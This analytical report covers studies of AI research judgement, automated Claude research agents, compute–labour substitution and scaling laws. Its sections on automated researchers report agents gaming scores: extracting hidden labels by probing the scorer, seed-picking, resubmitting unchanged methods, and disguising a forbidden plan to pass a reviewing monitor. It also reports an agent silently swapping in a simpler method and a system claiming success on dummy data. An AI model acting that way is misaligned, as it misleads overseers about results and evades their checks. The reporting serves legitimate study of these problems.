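In TasteVal, models could run an experiment and learn from it before choosing the next. In three other tests, models judge research without running any experiments. Models beat people in two of these tests and lose to them in the third, but each result depends partly on how the comparison was set up.

### Choosing the next step after a wrong turn

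Anthropic examined sessions from January to March 2026 in which its researchers worked with Claude on open-ended problems, such as finding out why a training run kept crashing. It picked 129 moments when a researcher chose a direction that led the session off course before it recovered. Anthropic gave several Claude models only the work up to each of these moments and had them propose a next step. A separate Claude, which was also shown how the session ended, judged whether the model's step or the researcher's was better.

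Claude Opus 4.5 won 51% of these comparisons, and Mythos Preview, tested in April 2026, won 64%. With 129 moments, chance could shift either figure by eight or nine percentage points.

The researcher had chosen badly at each of these moments, so the test favours the model. Suppose a person and a model are equally skilled, and each independently picks a good next step 70% of the time. If the test includes only moments when the person picked a bad step, the model wins 70% of the time and ties the other 30%. Splitting the ties evenly gives it 85% of the wins. If the test includes only moments when the person picked a good step, the model ties 70% of the time and loses the other 30%, so its share is 35%.

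Anthropic says the test does not compare the judgement of people and models on equal terms. To check the judge, it also tried 127 moments when the researcher's next move was already strong, and the models won only about 20% of the time. If Mythos Preview also won 20% of those comparisons, it would break even with the researchers only if about two-thirds of their decisions were detours, which seems far too many for skilled staff. The estimate is rough, because most decisions are probably neither clear mistakes nor especially good moves, but it suggests that Anthropic's researchers still chose better than the model on average.

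The judge also had information that the researcher's direction had failed, whereas nobody had tried the model's suggestion, which might have led to a different detour. The same imbalance in information worked against the models on the 127 strong moves.

The rise from 51% to 64% is more informative than either figure alone, because both models faced the same moments and had the same advantage. It fits TasteVal's finding that models are quickly getting better at deciding what to try next.

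### Predicting which idea will work

A lab could save a lot of GPU time if it could predict which ideas would fail. *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (Wen, Si and colleagues, 2025) tests whether a language model can do this. Each question describes two ideas with the same goal, such as two ways of getting a model to ignore its safety rules, and asks which did better on a set of benchmarks. The ideas and results come from conference papers. Both ideas in a pair come from the same paper, because results from different papers may reflect different test conditions. Every test pair includes at least one idea published after the training cutoff of the main model, GPT-4.1.

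Ordinary models, including OpenAI's o3, did no better than guessing. Wen and colleagues then trained GPT-4.1 on the outcomes of 6,000 earlier pairs and gave it a tool that searched older papers. This system chose correctly in 77% of 1,585 test pairs. When they instead trained GPT-4.1 to write out its reasoning before answering, accuracy fell to 48%. They suspect the reasoning was often unsound because the model had written it before becoming good at the task.

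For a human comparison, 25 experts in language processing judged 45 of the harder pairs. Five experts judged each pair, each spending about nine minutes on it, and their majority vote counted as the human answer.

| Who predicted | Correct out of 45 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote of five experts | 22 | 48.9% |
| Most accurate expert on each topic | 27 | 60.0% |
| Trained GPT-4.1 with paper search | 29 | 64.4% |

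The system clearly beat the majority vote, but it got only two more pairs right than the best expert on each topic. That comparison favours the experts, because Wen and colleagues picked the best ones after seeing the results. The scoring was also stricter for the system, which had to give the same answer when the researchers swapped the order of the two ideas.

The system was about as accurate when the older idea won as when the newer one did. This suggests that it did not score well just by recognising which idea was the authors' own, which usually wins because authors rarely publish a method that loses to the one they compare it with. Wen and colleagues also tested 289 other possible shortcuts, such as favouring the more specialised idea. The system's accuracy averaged 81% on pairs where the shortcut gave the right answer and 69% where it gave the wrong one. Shortcuts may therefore explain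 part of its success, but probably not most of it.

The system was less convincing on unpublished ideas. Researchers had already implemented a set of new prompting methods, spending an average of 103 hours on each. An AI system had proposed half of the methods. The system being tested correctly predicted whether the new method would beat the standard one in 21 of 33 cases, a score that coin flips would match or beat about 8% of the time.

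These results come from models now more than a year old. A later paper, *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026), used a large set of results from public leaderboards and found that small models trained for the task match or beat frontier models. It covers only language processing and does not establish how much such a model would help researchers decide what to try. Still, it supports the finding that training on past outcomes matters more for this skill than general ability does.

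### Judging whole research proposals

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, August 2026) tests a broader kind of judgement by having models compare two proposals for research in AI safety, the field that studies how to prevent harm from AI systems. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the proposals, using questions drawn from 93 real proposals that researchers had pitched to Anthropic's fellowship programme for projects that would take one or two people four months.

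Nobody carried out the projects, so the right answer is the one that experienced researchers preferred. Ten researchers with six months to four years of experience in the field scored the proposals from 1 to 5. At first, when one researcher preferred a proposal, others who had scored the same pair agreed only 53% of the time.

The researchers then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. Baig and colleagues kept a comparison only if one researcher was strongly confident about both proposals after the discussion and scored them at least two points apart. They also limited how often any proposal could appear. This left 92 pairs of proposals, and they estimate that researchers who were not in the same discussion would agree with the chosen answers 77% of the time.

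Claude Fable 5 agreed with the chosen answers 60% of the time at its highest reasoning effort and 48% at low effort. None of the other models was distinguishable from random guessing, which on 92 pairs usually gives a score between 40% and 60%.

The models struggled partly because they misjudged what the researchers were looking for. In 18 pairs, both proposals answered the same question. The instructions told both people and models not to focus on how well a proposal answered it, but the models often did. Fable 5 was right on 69% of the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions, which implies that it was right on only about a quarter of the 18. When Baig and colleagues hid the question, models' accuracy on those 18 pairs rose by 17 percentage points. Swapping the order of two proposals could also change the models' stated probabilities by up to 25 points.

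On the forum LessWrong, one reader of *TASTE* objected that the researchers, unlike the models, could discuss their judgements. The reply accepted that a fairer conclusion might be that models do worse than pairs of researchers after a discussion. Another reader calculated that people had spent only about ten minutes on each proposal, while Fable 5 had written little and could not search the web. The test therefore compares fairly quick opinions from both people and models. A lab would presumably think for longer before committing several people for months.

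### Three kinds of right answer

The tests differ in what the model chooses between and in how the testers decide who is right.

| Test | What the model chooses between | What counts as right | Best model's score | Human comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's detours | Its own next step and a researcher's | The opinion of a Claude that knows how the session ended | 64% | Moments when the researcher had chosen badly |
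| Wen and colleagues | Two methods with the same goal | Measured results on benchmarks | 77%, or 64% on the pairs people tried | 49% for a majority vote |
| Baig and colleagues | Two whole projects | The preference of a confident expert | 60% | 77% agreement with other experts |

A test that treats experts' preferences as the right answers cannot show that a model has better judgement than the experts. Suppose the proposal the experts prefer is the better one in 75% of pairs. A model that picks the better proposal 90% of the time, and makes its mistakes independently of theirs, would agree with them in only 70% of pairs. Two experts who make the same mistakes could agree more often than that. A score of 60% therefore cannot distinguish poor judgement from judgement that differs from the experts', though nothing suggests that Fable 5 has better judgement than the researchers.

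Wen and colleagues' study gives some reason to doubt expert preference as a standard. Its experts were working in their own field, yet their majority vote predicted results no better than chance. The preferences in TASTE are probably more reliable, because discussion corrected some plain errors, such as the 17% of disagreements in which one researcher had misread the proposal. But in 23% of the disagreements, the researchers expected different things of a technique or of future AI systems, and only an experiment could show who was right. Another 21% arose because they gave different weight to qualities such as importance and novelty, which experiments can't settle.

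The tests also differed in how much evidence they gave the models. At Anthropic's detours, models could read the errors and results from the session so far. The models Jaffe and Sherburn tested also had results to work from. In the other two tests, models read descriptions of the ideas but saw no results from trying them. Reacting sensibly to new evidence may be easier for a model than predicting results from a description.

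The kinds of choice also differ in how easily a company can train models to make them. According to the reply on LessWrong, companies will probably build many tests based on research whose results are easy to check and train models to do well on them, but nobody knows how far that skill will carry over to research whose results are not easy to check. Training on outcomes can teach a model a lot, as it did for GPT-4.1, which had been guessing before. A company has thousands of benchmark results to train on, but far fewer records of which four-month projects turned out to matter.

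The distinction between strategic and tactical taste explains much of the pattern, but not all of it. Choosing a step within a session is tactical, since the problem is already fixed, and choosing between two methods with the same goal is mostly tactical too. Comparing whole projects also requires strategic taste, because the researchers had to consider whether a problem was worth solving. Models do better on the tactical tests. Within TASTE, though, Fable 5 did worst on the most tactical pairs, those that answered the same question. The wording of the task misled it on these pairs, so a low score on a test of strategic taste is not always due to a lack of strategic taste.

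### The choice that matters most for acceleration

Tactical choices matter most to the argument that coding agents speed up AI research. A lab chooses its research problems only occasionally, but it constantly decides which experiment to run next. If agents make experiments easy to set up, people will have more of these decisions to make and will struggle to give each one much thought. Anthropic says its staff, working with its models, already come up with far more ideas than the company can pursue.

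Even a mediocre predictor of results would help in that position. Take the smaller of the two invented labs, which has enough chips for 100 experiments a month and finds 10 improvements. Suppose it has 200 ideas, of which one in ten would work. It sorts them into random pairs and tests only the idea in each pair that a predictor prefers. On average, both ideas work in 1% of pairs and exactly one works in 18%, so:

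success rate = 0.01 + 0.18 × the predictor's accuracy

| Predictor's accuracy | Improvements from 100 experiments |
|---|---|
| 50% (guessing) | 10 |
| 64% | 12.5 |
| 77% | 14.9 |
| 100% | 19 |

The lab would find 25% more improvements with the same chips if its predictor were as accurate as Wen and colleagues' system was on the pairs people tried. At 77% accuracy, it would find almost 50% more. These gains depend on the predictor being as accurate on the lab's own ideas as on published ones, which is uncertain because the system did worse on unpublished ideas.

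A poor strategic choice does more harm than a poor tactical one, because every experiment on an unimportant problem is wasted. But people can keep making the strategic choices, and they will have more time for them if agents do the coding and help choose the experiments. Models' weak strategic taste therefore limits how much they can accelerate AI research but does not prevent them from accelerating it.

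Deciding whether a change that works on a small model deserves a test on a large one commits more compute than any other tactical choice. None of the three tests covers this decision directly. Wen and colleagues' task comes closest because it involves making a prediction before anyone spends money on the experiment, but its answers come from academic papers rather than the large runs inside AI companies.

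## Anthropic's automated researchers: AI running the whole cycle

Tests of research judgement measure one decision at a time. In a few recent studies, AI agents have gone through the whole research cycle, from proposing an idea to running the experiment and deciding what to try next. *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen, Qiu and colleagues, April 2026) describes a team of Claude agents that did far better than two of the paper's authors on an open problem in AI safety. Most of the authors work at Anthropic. Jiaxin Wen, the first author, also led the 2025 study on predicting which research ideas would work.

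### A weak model teaching a strong one

People may one day have to supervise AI systems more capable than they are. Researchers study a small version of this problem with two existing models. The weaker model labels a set of examples, making some mistakes, and the stronger model trains on those labels. Researchers want the stronger model to do better than the weaker one, and ideally as well as if it had trained on the correct labels.

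Wen and colleagues used two small open models, with 0.5 billion and 4 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts). In the main task, the student had to pick the better of two chatbot answers. The score is the share of the performance gap that the student recovers:

share recovered = (student − teacher) ÷ (student trained on correct labels − teacher)

For example, suppose the teacher is right 60% of the time and a student trained on correct labels is right 80% of the time. A student that is right 64.6% of the time has recovered 0.23 of the gap, and one that is right 79.4% of the time has recovered 0.97.

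Two of the study's authors spent seven days tuning four existing methods and reached a score of 0.23. Nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 reached 0.97 within five days. The agents ran for 800 hours in total and cost about $18,000 in computing and model use.

The comparison is slightly unfair to the human researchers. If they worked eight-hour days, they put in 112 hours between them, about a seventh of the agents' total. They also tuned methods from earlier papers, while the agents could invent their own. At $150 an hour, the rate Anthropic paid researchers in a later study, the humans' 112 hours would cost $16,800, about as much as the agents cost. But the agents got a much better result, and a lab can start nine more agents far more easily than it can hire two more researchers.

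### How the agents worked

Each agent had its own sandbox, an isolated computing environment where it could write code and train models. It posted its findings to a shared forum and uploaded its code so that the other agents could build on it. The correct labels stayed on a separate server, where agents sent their predictions to be scored. A training run took less than two hours, so an agent could learn from one result and try something else the same day.

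The agents chose what order to work in, and they often tested an idea's main assumption with a quick experiment before starting a full run. During development, Wen and colleagues had tried a fixed sequence of planning, coding and full training, but it worked less well. Writing a long list of detailed ideas in advance also gave much worse results, because many ideas that sounded sensible failed in practice. This fits the tests of research judgement, where models did better when they had some results to react to.

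People gave each agent a different, loosely worded research direction. Without these directions, the agents soon converged on a few approaches, improved more slowly and finished with a lower score. Anthropic says the agents designed every experiment themselves and that people's only meaningful role was setting direction. But people had also chosen the problem and written the scoring rules before the agents started.

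The table describes five of the agents' methods.

| Method | Share of the gap recovered |
|---|---|
| Look inside the strong model for a signal of which answer is better, and give more weight to examples where it agrees with the weak model's label | 0.93 |
| Estimate when the weak model tends to be wrong, and correct its labels | 0.78 |
| Keep the half of the examples whose labels best fit how the strong model groups similar text | 0.75 |
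| Train first on the examples the weak model is surest about, then on all of them | 0.68 |
| Soften the labels of examples that the strong model finds hard to learn | 0.62 |
| Best method tuned by people | 0.23 |

Several of these came from directions that the authors had expected to fail. Most combine existing techniques, as the submissions in TasteVal did.

### Where the methods stopped working

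Wen and colleagues then tried two of the methods on new tasks, judging answers to maths problems and judging computer programs. They allowed changes to settings but not to the methods. The best method worked on both tasks. The other worked on maths but failed on code because it relied on the strong model's first guesses, which were poor for code.

They also tried the label-correcting method, which had scored 0.78, on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's own training systems. It improved the result by half a point, too little to distinguish from noise. They suspect that they applied it badly, since they tried only one simple way of getting the model to state its preferences. One failed attempt with one method doesn't show that the others would fail. But an idea from a small model is useful to an AI company only if it also works on the company's larger models, and the agents tended to find tricks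 that suited the particular models and data they were given.

The agents also gamed the score in ways none of the authors had predicted. In the maths task, they noticed that the most common answer to a problem was usually right, so they could ignore the weak model. In the coding task, they ran the programs to see which ones worked. Some trained the same model with many random starting values and kept the version that happened to score best.

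One agent extracted hidden labels by changing its prediction for a single example, leaving the others unchanged, and checking whether the score went up. It did this for the five examples it was least sure about. Limiting the number of submissions stopped such tricks only when the limit was extreme, around ten submissions in hundreds of hours of work.

The main result comes from the chatbot task because it was the hardest of the three to game. Even so, 0.97 is probably somewhat too high, since the agents could submit as often as they liked and keep whatever scored best. The best method's success on the two new tasks is stronger evidence that it works.

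### Ten failures in small models

A second study, in August 2026, used more problems and more safeguards. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had agents reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour in small open models, including deception, claims that a source doesn't support, and sycophancy (giving in to a user's mistaken belief).

Five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each behaviour for up to 48 hours. Each attempt used about 30 minutes of training on one GPU. The score was a geometric mean across three to five public benchmarks, so a method that failed to improve even one of them scored zero. A method was disqualified if it made the model clearly worse at general knowledge, maths or following instructions. Before each run, the agent had to write a short paper describing its method, and it could not change the paper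 after seeing the result. Another model compared the paper with the code.

For each of the ten behaviours, the top method also improved the score on another benchmark the agents never saw. The improvements held when Chen and colleagues applied the methods to models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large.

For comparison, 28 researchers with an average of two and a half years' experience in AI safety submitted 30 ideas covering seven of the behaviours. They had up to eight hours for each idea. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven behaviours, overtaking it after 6.4 hours on average.

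However, the people never saw a result and could not revise their ideas, while the agents' winner was the best of about 150 attempts. Suppose that people and agents have equally good ideas, and one idea in twenty is excellent. Four human ideas, roughly the number for each behaviour, would include an excellent one only 19% of the time, while 150 ideas would almost certainly include one. The agents could therefore have won just by making more attempts, and Chen and colleagues don't treat the result as a direct comparison. Extra attempts by agents are cheap, though, because an agent cost about $4 an hour in model use, compared with $150 for a researcher.

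Another part of the study provides better evidence about judgement. Chen and colleagues started 30 runs from a human idea and let another 30 choose their own direction, and the two groups did about equally well. In April, assigned directions had helped a lot. The August agents used a newer model and began by reading a shared survey of earlier research, and either change could explain the difference. The survey also gave all the agents plenty of human ideas to draw on. They stayed close to it, and 98% of the methods for reducing sycophancy used the same basic technique.

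The safeguards seem to have worked better than those in April. A monitoring system flagged cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. In most cases, an agent resubmitted an unchanged method in the hope of a better score, which one agent described as "just a lottery on a fixed-quality model". Other agents imitated a benchmark's format in their training data or disguised a forbidden plan to get it past the reviewer. Only one of the 39 attempts reached the top three for its behaviour. The true rate of cheating may be higher, because the monitor could have missed some.

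Two teams of 12 agents also spent a week each on larger open models, with 32 billion and 72 billion parameters, and reduced all ten behaviours at the same time. In a separate test, Claude Sonnet 5 created training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model than itself. It tried more than 50 solutions in about 60 hours. The best used only about 2,400 training examples and brought the model to 65% on a test of its behaviour. The released version of Opus 4.8, which went through all of Anthropic's alignment training, scores 72%.

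Of these experiments, this one comes closest to work on a frontier model, and it went much better than the attempt with Sonnet 4. One likely reason is that the agent could test its ideas directly on the model it was trying to improve, so they didn't have to carry over from a smaller one. However, the early version had already received some safety training, and the test covered only the ten behaviours the agent was trying to fix.

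### Speeding up a training program

Agents can also reduce the computing time experiments need. Anthropic asks each new model it releases to speed up a program that trains a small AI model as much as possible without failing a set of correctness checks. The new model rewrites the code, runs it, times it and tries again. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the program about 3 times as fast on average. In April 2026, Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast.

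Anthropic warns against reading the figure of 52 as a speedup of real training, because the figure depends heavily on how slow the program was at first. The rise from 3 to 52 on the same program is more informative, because it shows that models became much better at this kind of work in under a year.

This skill could help a lab that has no spare chips. The smaller of the two invented labs has enough chips for 100 experiments a month, so agents that made each one run twice as fast would raise the limit to 200. Engineers at a real lab have presumably already removed most of the waste from the programs they use every day. If agents could save only a tenth of the GPU time, the invented lab could run 111 experiments. Agents may be able to save more on code for new experiments, which nobody has had time to optimise.

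### Writing research papers without a score

Agents have done worse when they had to judge their own results. Trehan and Chopra (2026), in *Why LLMs Aren’t Scientists Yet*, built a system meant to turn a machine-learning idea into a finished paper. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro proposed ideas, planned experiments and assessed the results, while two Claude models wrote the code and the paper. People chose four ideas for the system to pursue, after consulting the researchers whose papers had inspired them.

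Three of the four attempts failed. The fourth produced a paper on why one method fails to detect jailbreaks, which are prompts that trick a model into breaking its safety rules. A conference that required AI systems as first authors accepted the paper, along with 47 of the other 253 valid submissions. Chan and colleagues mention another automated system whose paper passed peer review at a workshop of a leading machine-learning conference.

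Some of the failures were ordinary coding problems. The agents used outdated software libraries, forgot earlier settings and ignored instructions in favour of whatever was common in their training data. In one project, training hit a time limit after 1% of the planned steps. The agent treated this as a fault and replaced the method it was supposed to test with a simpler, standard one, so even a perfect run would not have tested the original idea.

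Other failures were errors of judgement. In one case, the system kept testing an idea even though its baseline, the existing method used for comparison, performed 95% below the published level. In another, it reported that its hypothesis was correct when the program had received only a dummy signal instead of real data. Even in the successful project, a person had to point out that some of the output was meaningless.

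These models are now well over a year old, and four projects are too few to say how common each failure was. Newer models would probably avoid most of the coding problems, but they may still accept results too readily, since the models in TasteVal rarely repeated an experiment to check its result. In Anthropic's two studies, a method that did nothing got a low score within hours, and the agent moved on. Trehan and Chopra's system had no outside score, so a meaningless result could end up in a draft paper.

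### The share of research that Claude leads

In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* looked more broadly at how much research the company's agents do. Anthropic rated its research and development work on Epoch AI's scale, which runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (no human involvement). To do this, it examined Slack messages and other internal records, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*

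Chan and colleagues report that the share of work at AL4, where Claude "leads", rose from 1% in March to 26% in August. At AL4, the AI can do most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises, according to Engadget's *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, meaning Claude did at least large parts of it under close direction. None of the work was at AL5.

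Claude can do "most of a task" while a person does the hardest part, and someone still has to write the prompt. The scale therefore doesn't show that Claude chose what to work on for 26% of Anthropic's research. OpenAI's definition of a research intern is similar in this respect.

The figure can't easily be converted into a speedup either. If the 26% took no human time and everything else went at its old pace, staff would get through 1/0.74, or 1.35, times as much work. But supervising Claude takes time, and Claude also speeds up much of the work it doesn't lead. The share would also rise if staff gave Claude extra tasks on top of their old work.

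Anthropic calls the index a prototype. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* notes that the company acknowledges there is no standard way for companies to measure AI's role in R&D, and that using AI to evaluate AI's work is risky. A change in method is unlikely to explain a rise from 1% to 26% in five months, but the exact figures are less reliable than the upward trend.

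### How much research has a cheap and trustworthy score

The agents did best on problems where they could get a score quickly and cheaply, and where people had good reason to trust it. Wen and colleagues call such problems "outcome-gradable". Making the scores trustworthy took a lot of work, including keeping test data hidden and using monitors to read the agents' code.

The computing power each attempt needs matters just as much. In the August study, 150 attempts at half an hour each used about 75 GPU-hours of training. If each attempt instead took a week on 1,000 GPUs, the same search would use 25 million GPU-hours, more than two years' supply for the larger of the invented labs. At that scale, an agent that succeeds by trying 150 things is of little use unless it can tell in advance which few to try.

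Plenty of frontier research can be scored quickly and with little compute. Researchers can time a program, or train a small model on a new mixture of data and measure its errors within hours. Benchmarks also exist for much of the work of improving a finished model's behaviour. But results from small models don't always hold for large ones, and most of a lab's compute goes on large runs. Experiments that can be scored quickly probably account for a large share of the experiments a lab runs but a much smaller share of the compute it uses.

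Some research has no good score. Chen and colleagues point out that agents can't work on a failure that nobody has discovered or built a benchmark for, and that some failures may appear only after a model has worked for days. Wen and colleagues add that a company also cares whether a method runs efficiently on its chips and fits its existing systems, which a single number rarely captures.

People can let agents work on more kinds of problems by designing better scores. Wen and colleagues expect designing scores to replace having ideas and carrying them out as the main bottleneck in safety research. METR rates the newest models as only borderline useful at this task. Chen and colleagues suggest training models to forecast the results of expensive experiments, or finding quick measurements that predict them. Either would make large experiments more like the small ones at which agents already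 do well.

So far, AI can't make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training on its own, although researchers at Anthropic report "signs of life", according to Globaia's summary of METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

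## Can more research labour make up for scarce compute?

Anthropic's agents could succeed by making many attempts because each attempt needed little compute, but a lab whose chips are already busy cannot run more large experiments just by adding labour. It can only try to learn more from each one. The elasticity of substitution measures how easily labour can replace compute, and Whitfill and Wu were the first to try to estimate it for AI companies. In one of their two estimates, labour replaces compute easily, and in the other it cannot replace compute at all.

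### What companies bought as prices changed

Nobody can observe the elasticity directly, so Whitfill and Wu infer it from what companies buy. If labour and compute can easily replace each other, a company will buy much more of whichever becomes cheaper. If it needs them in fixed proportions, it will buy them in those proportions whatever they cost.

A company that does its research as cheaply as possible spends until the last dollar on labour adds as much research as the last dollar on compute. Combined with the elasticity formula from the start of the report, that condition gives:

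log(compute per researcher) = s × log(wage ÷ price of compute) + a constant

When compute becomes 1% cheaper relative to labour, a company uses about s% more compute per researcher. Whitfill and Wu estimate s by fitting it to 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. The companies are OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek, and the years run from 2014 to 2024, mostly before AI did much of the research.

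The data are rough. DeepMind's accounts and OpenAI's early ones give total spending on staff, but most of the other wage figures come from job advertisements, salary websites and news reports. The price of compute is the rental price of the GPUs each company probably used that year. Headcounts include sales and product staff, which doesn't distort the results if researchers were always the same share of the total.

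The least reliable figure is the one for experiment compute. Whitfill and Wu had estimates of each company's training compute, but for research compute they had only one press report that OpenAI spent a third as much on it as on training in 2024. They applied that ratio to every company in every year. The ratio now looks much too low, because *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) finds that experiments and other exploratory work use more compute than final runs. An error by the same factor every year would change only the constant in the equation, but if the true ratio changed over the decade, the estimate of s could be badly wrong.

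### One set of purchases, two elasticities

Whitfill and Wu's any-size version counts every GPU-hour of experiments alike. Their near-frontier version assumes that useful experiments have to grow along with the company's largest models, so what matters is how many such experiments it can afford:

near-frontier experiments = x × experiment compute ÷ training compute

Here x is the frontier model's compute divided by the compute of the smallest experiment that is still informative. If a run with a thousandth of the frontier model's compute is enough, x is 1,000.

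| Version | Estimated elasticity | Approximate 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| Any-size | 2.58 | 1.3 to 3.9 |
| Near-frontier | −0.10 | −0.9 to 0.7 |

The ranges use the larger of the two standard errors that Whitfill and Wu give for each estimate. Elasticity cannot be below zero in their model, so they read the lower figure as roughly zero.

The same purchases can produce both results. In a made-up example, a company's staff and wages stay the same while the price of a GPU-hour falls to a tenth. The company responds by using 100 times as much compute, both for experiments and for final training runs. In the any-size version, compute per researcher rises a hundredfold when its relative price falls tenfold, so the elasticity is log 100 ÷ log 10, or 2. In the near-frontier version, each experiment now takes 100 times as many GPU-hours at a tenth of the price, so it costs ten times as much. The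 company still runs as many experiments per researcher as before despite the higher price, which implies an elasticity of zero.

The real companies followed a similar pattern. Compute became much cheaper relative to wages, but frontier models grew so quickly that the cost of a near-frontier experiment rose faster than wages.

Both versions have serious problems. The near-frontier version accounts for 98% of the variation in the data, but this is weaker evidence than it seems because Whitfill and Wu calculated experiment compute as a third of training compute, which puts training compute on both sides of their equation. The same assumption implies that every company ran the same number of near-frontier experiments every year, and they admit this could make the estimate badly wrong.

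The any-size version uses better data but fails a simple check. If the size of experiments didn't matter, accounting for training compute should not have changed the estimate, but the estimate fell from 2.58 to about zero. Companies may also have bought more compute because they had learned that bigger models work better, or because investors gave them more money. In the any-size version, such purchases would wrongly appear as easy substitution.

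The any-size estimate also depends on choices about the data. It falls from 2.58 to 1.49 with data from 2020 onwards, and to 0.89 when Whitfill and Wu calculate compute prices differently. Of these three values, only 0.89 implies a ceiling on what extra labour can achieve, though they describe the results of these checks as qualitatively similar. The near-frontier estimate stays close to zero or below it in all their checks.

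A reader of Forethought's paper on compute bottlenecks gave a further reason to doubt a very low elasticity. The ratio of labour to compute in AI research has changed by orders of magnitude without either input becoming a hard limit. The paper's author found this a persuasive argument against the simple formula, but a less persuasive one if the scarce input is near-frontier experiments.

How much the disagreement matters depends on how much labour AI adds. The table applies the elasticity formula with compute fixed and labour and compute weighted equally. The first column of results uses 2.5 times the labour, Kwa's central estimate of labour uplift at Anthropic.

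| Elasticity | Pace with 2.5 times the labour | Pace with 1,000 times the labour |
|---|---|---|
| 2.58 | 1.7 | 330 |
| 0.89 | 1.6 | 16 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 |

For the agents of 2026, it hardly matters whether the elasticity is 2.58 or 0.89. What matters is whether it is close to zero.

### What would settle it

Companies could answer much of this question by publishing their records of how much compute they use for experiments each year and how large those experiments are. Chan and colleagues want governments to consider requiring companies to report how they divide R&D spending among people, compute for experiments and compute for running AI researchers.

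Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, suggest giving researchers randomly chosen compute budgets and comparing how much they discover. If researchers with a tenth of the compute made nearly as many useful discoveries as the others, labour would evidently be a good substitute for compute. Assigning budgets at random would remove the main flaw in the company data, which is that compute, staff and ambition all grew together.

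Ho and Whitfill also propose testing how often algorithms that work in small training runs still work in large ones. A full test would need enough compute for a frontier training run, which only a few companies have, and they doubt that experiments alone will settle the matter. One reader replied that existing machine-learning research probably covers most of what they want to know, and it does cover a good deal about whether results from small runs hold in large ones.

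### Small runs as a guide to large ones

The best argument for small experiments comes from scaling laws. As developers train a language model with more compute, its average error in predicting text falls along a smooth curve:

error = E + A ÷ C^b

C is the training compute, E is the error that no amount of compute removes, and A and b are constants. A team can fit the curve to a series of small runs and extend it to estimate how a large run will turn out. Chan and colleagues point out that researchers can already extrapolate from very small runs, and that more research could improve the methods.

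Scaling laws also help a team compare two training methods. If both have the same b, the better one saves the same proportion of compute at every size, so the result of a small test holds for a large model. If b differs, the advantage grows or shrinks with size, and the team needs several runs of each method to tell which.

An earlier study had estimated that better algorithms made language models about 22,000 times as efficient with training compute between 2012 and 2023. To find out where the gains came from, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, trained small Transformers with one component at a time changed back to an older version. Most components made less than a twofold difference. A modern Transformer with all of the improvements was 7.9 times as efficient as an LSTM, an earlier kind of network. Multiplying the separate gains gives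 21.7 times, so a lab that tests changes one at a time can overestimate their combined effect.

They then trained models of several sizes, up to 29 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards. The Transformer's advantage over the LSTM grew from 7.9 times to 29 times as they raised the performance both had to reach. Extending the curves gives an advantage of about 77 times at 2017 compute budgets. By 2023, even an early Transformer had an estimated advantage of 352 times over LSTMs.

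The other improvement whose benefit grew with size was a correction to a scaling law. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues published advice on how to divide a training budget between a larger model and more data. They recommended too little data, partly because the models in their experiments were so small. In 2022 another team found a better division, known as Chinchilla scaling after the model they trained with it. The two methods perform about equally well in the range that Kaplan's team tested, but at 2023 budgets a developer still following the old advice would have needed 3.7 times as much compute to get the same performance.

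Gundlach and colleagues can account for a 3,360-fold gain in efficiency, or 11.7 doublings, of which about 10.4 come from the two improvements that depend on size. The researchers warn that labs may struggle to recognise such improvements before using a lot of compute, and that some algorithms might make small models worse while making large ones better.

These findings support both sides. Most of the changes tested gave about the same gain at every size, so a small experiment would have measured their value correctly. But most of the total gain came from two changes, the Transformer and the correction to Kaplan's advice, whose value a small experiment would have greatly underestimated. It would still have shown that the Transformer was better, since the Transformer was already well ahead at that size, and would have missed only the correction.

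Using this study against small experiments is also somewhat inconsistent, because the study relies on them. Gundlach and colleagues trained very small models to discover that the Transformer's advantage grows with scale, and they extrapolated a long way to reach their figure of 352 for 2023. Anyone who thinks such extrapolations are worthless has little reason to believe that figure.

Still, long extrapolations magnify errors. If a method's advantage grows in proportion to compute raised to the power 0.3, a millionfold increase in compute increases the advantage 63-fold. If small runs give an exponent that is a quarter too low or too high, the prediction will be 22-fold or 178-fold. When Gundlach and colleagues varied the gap between the exponents by this much, the two improvements still accounted for most of the gain, but the multipliers changed. The study also stops in 2023, includes no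 experiments on training data, and leaves out reinforcement learning, which has since become a large part of training.

The practical question for a lab short of chips is whether small tests are good enough to pick the ideas that deserve a full experiment. The smaller of the two invented labs has 500,000 GPU-hours a month and 200 ideas, of which 20 would work. A full experiment takes 5,000 GPU-hours, so without screening the lab tests 100 ideas and finds 10 improvements.

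Suppose the lab first tests all 200 ideas at a tenth of the size. This takes 100,000 GPU-hours and leaves enough for 80 full experiments. If 18 of the 20 good ideas go forward, the lab finds 18 improvements. If the small tests are no better than chance, only 8 good ideas go forward, and the lab would have done better without the tests. The lab breaks even if half of the good ideas go forward.

Coding agents can also save compute by reducing the labour needed for screening. At 40 researcher-hours per experiment, the 280 small and full runs would need 11,200 hours of labour, but the lab has only 4,000. If agents cut the time to 10 hours per experiment, the runs would need 2,800 hours, which is within the lab's limit.

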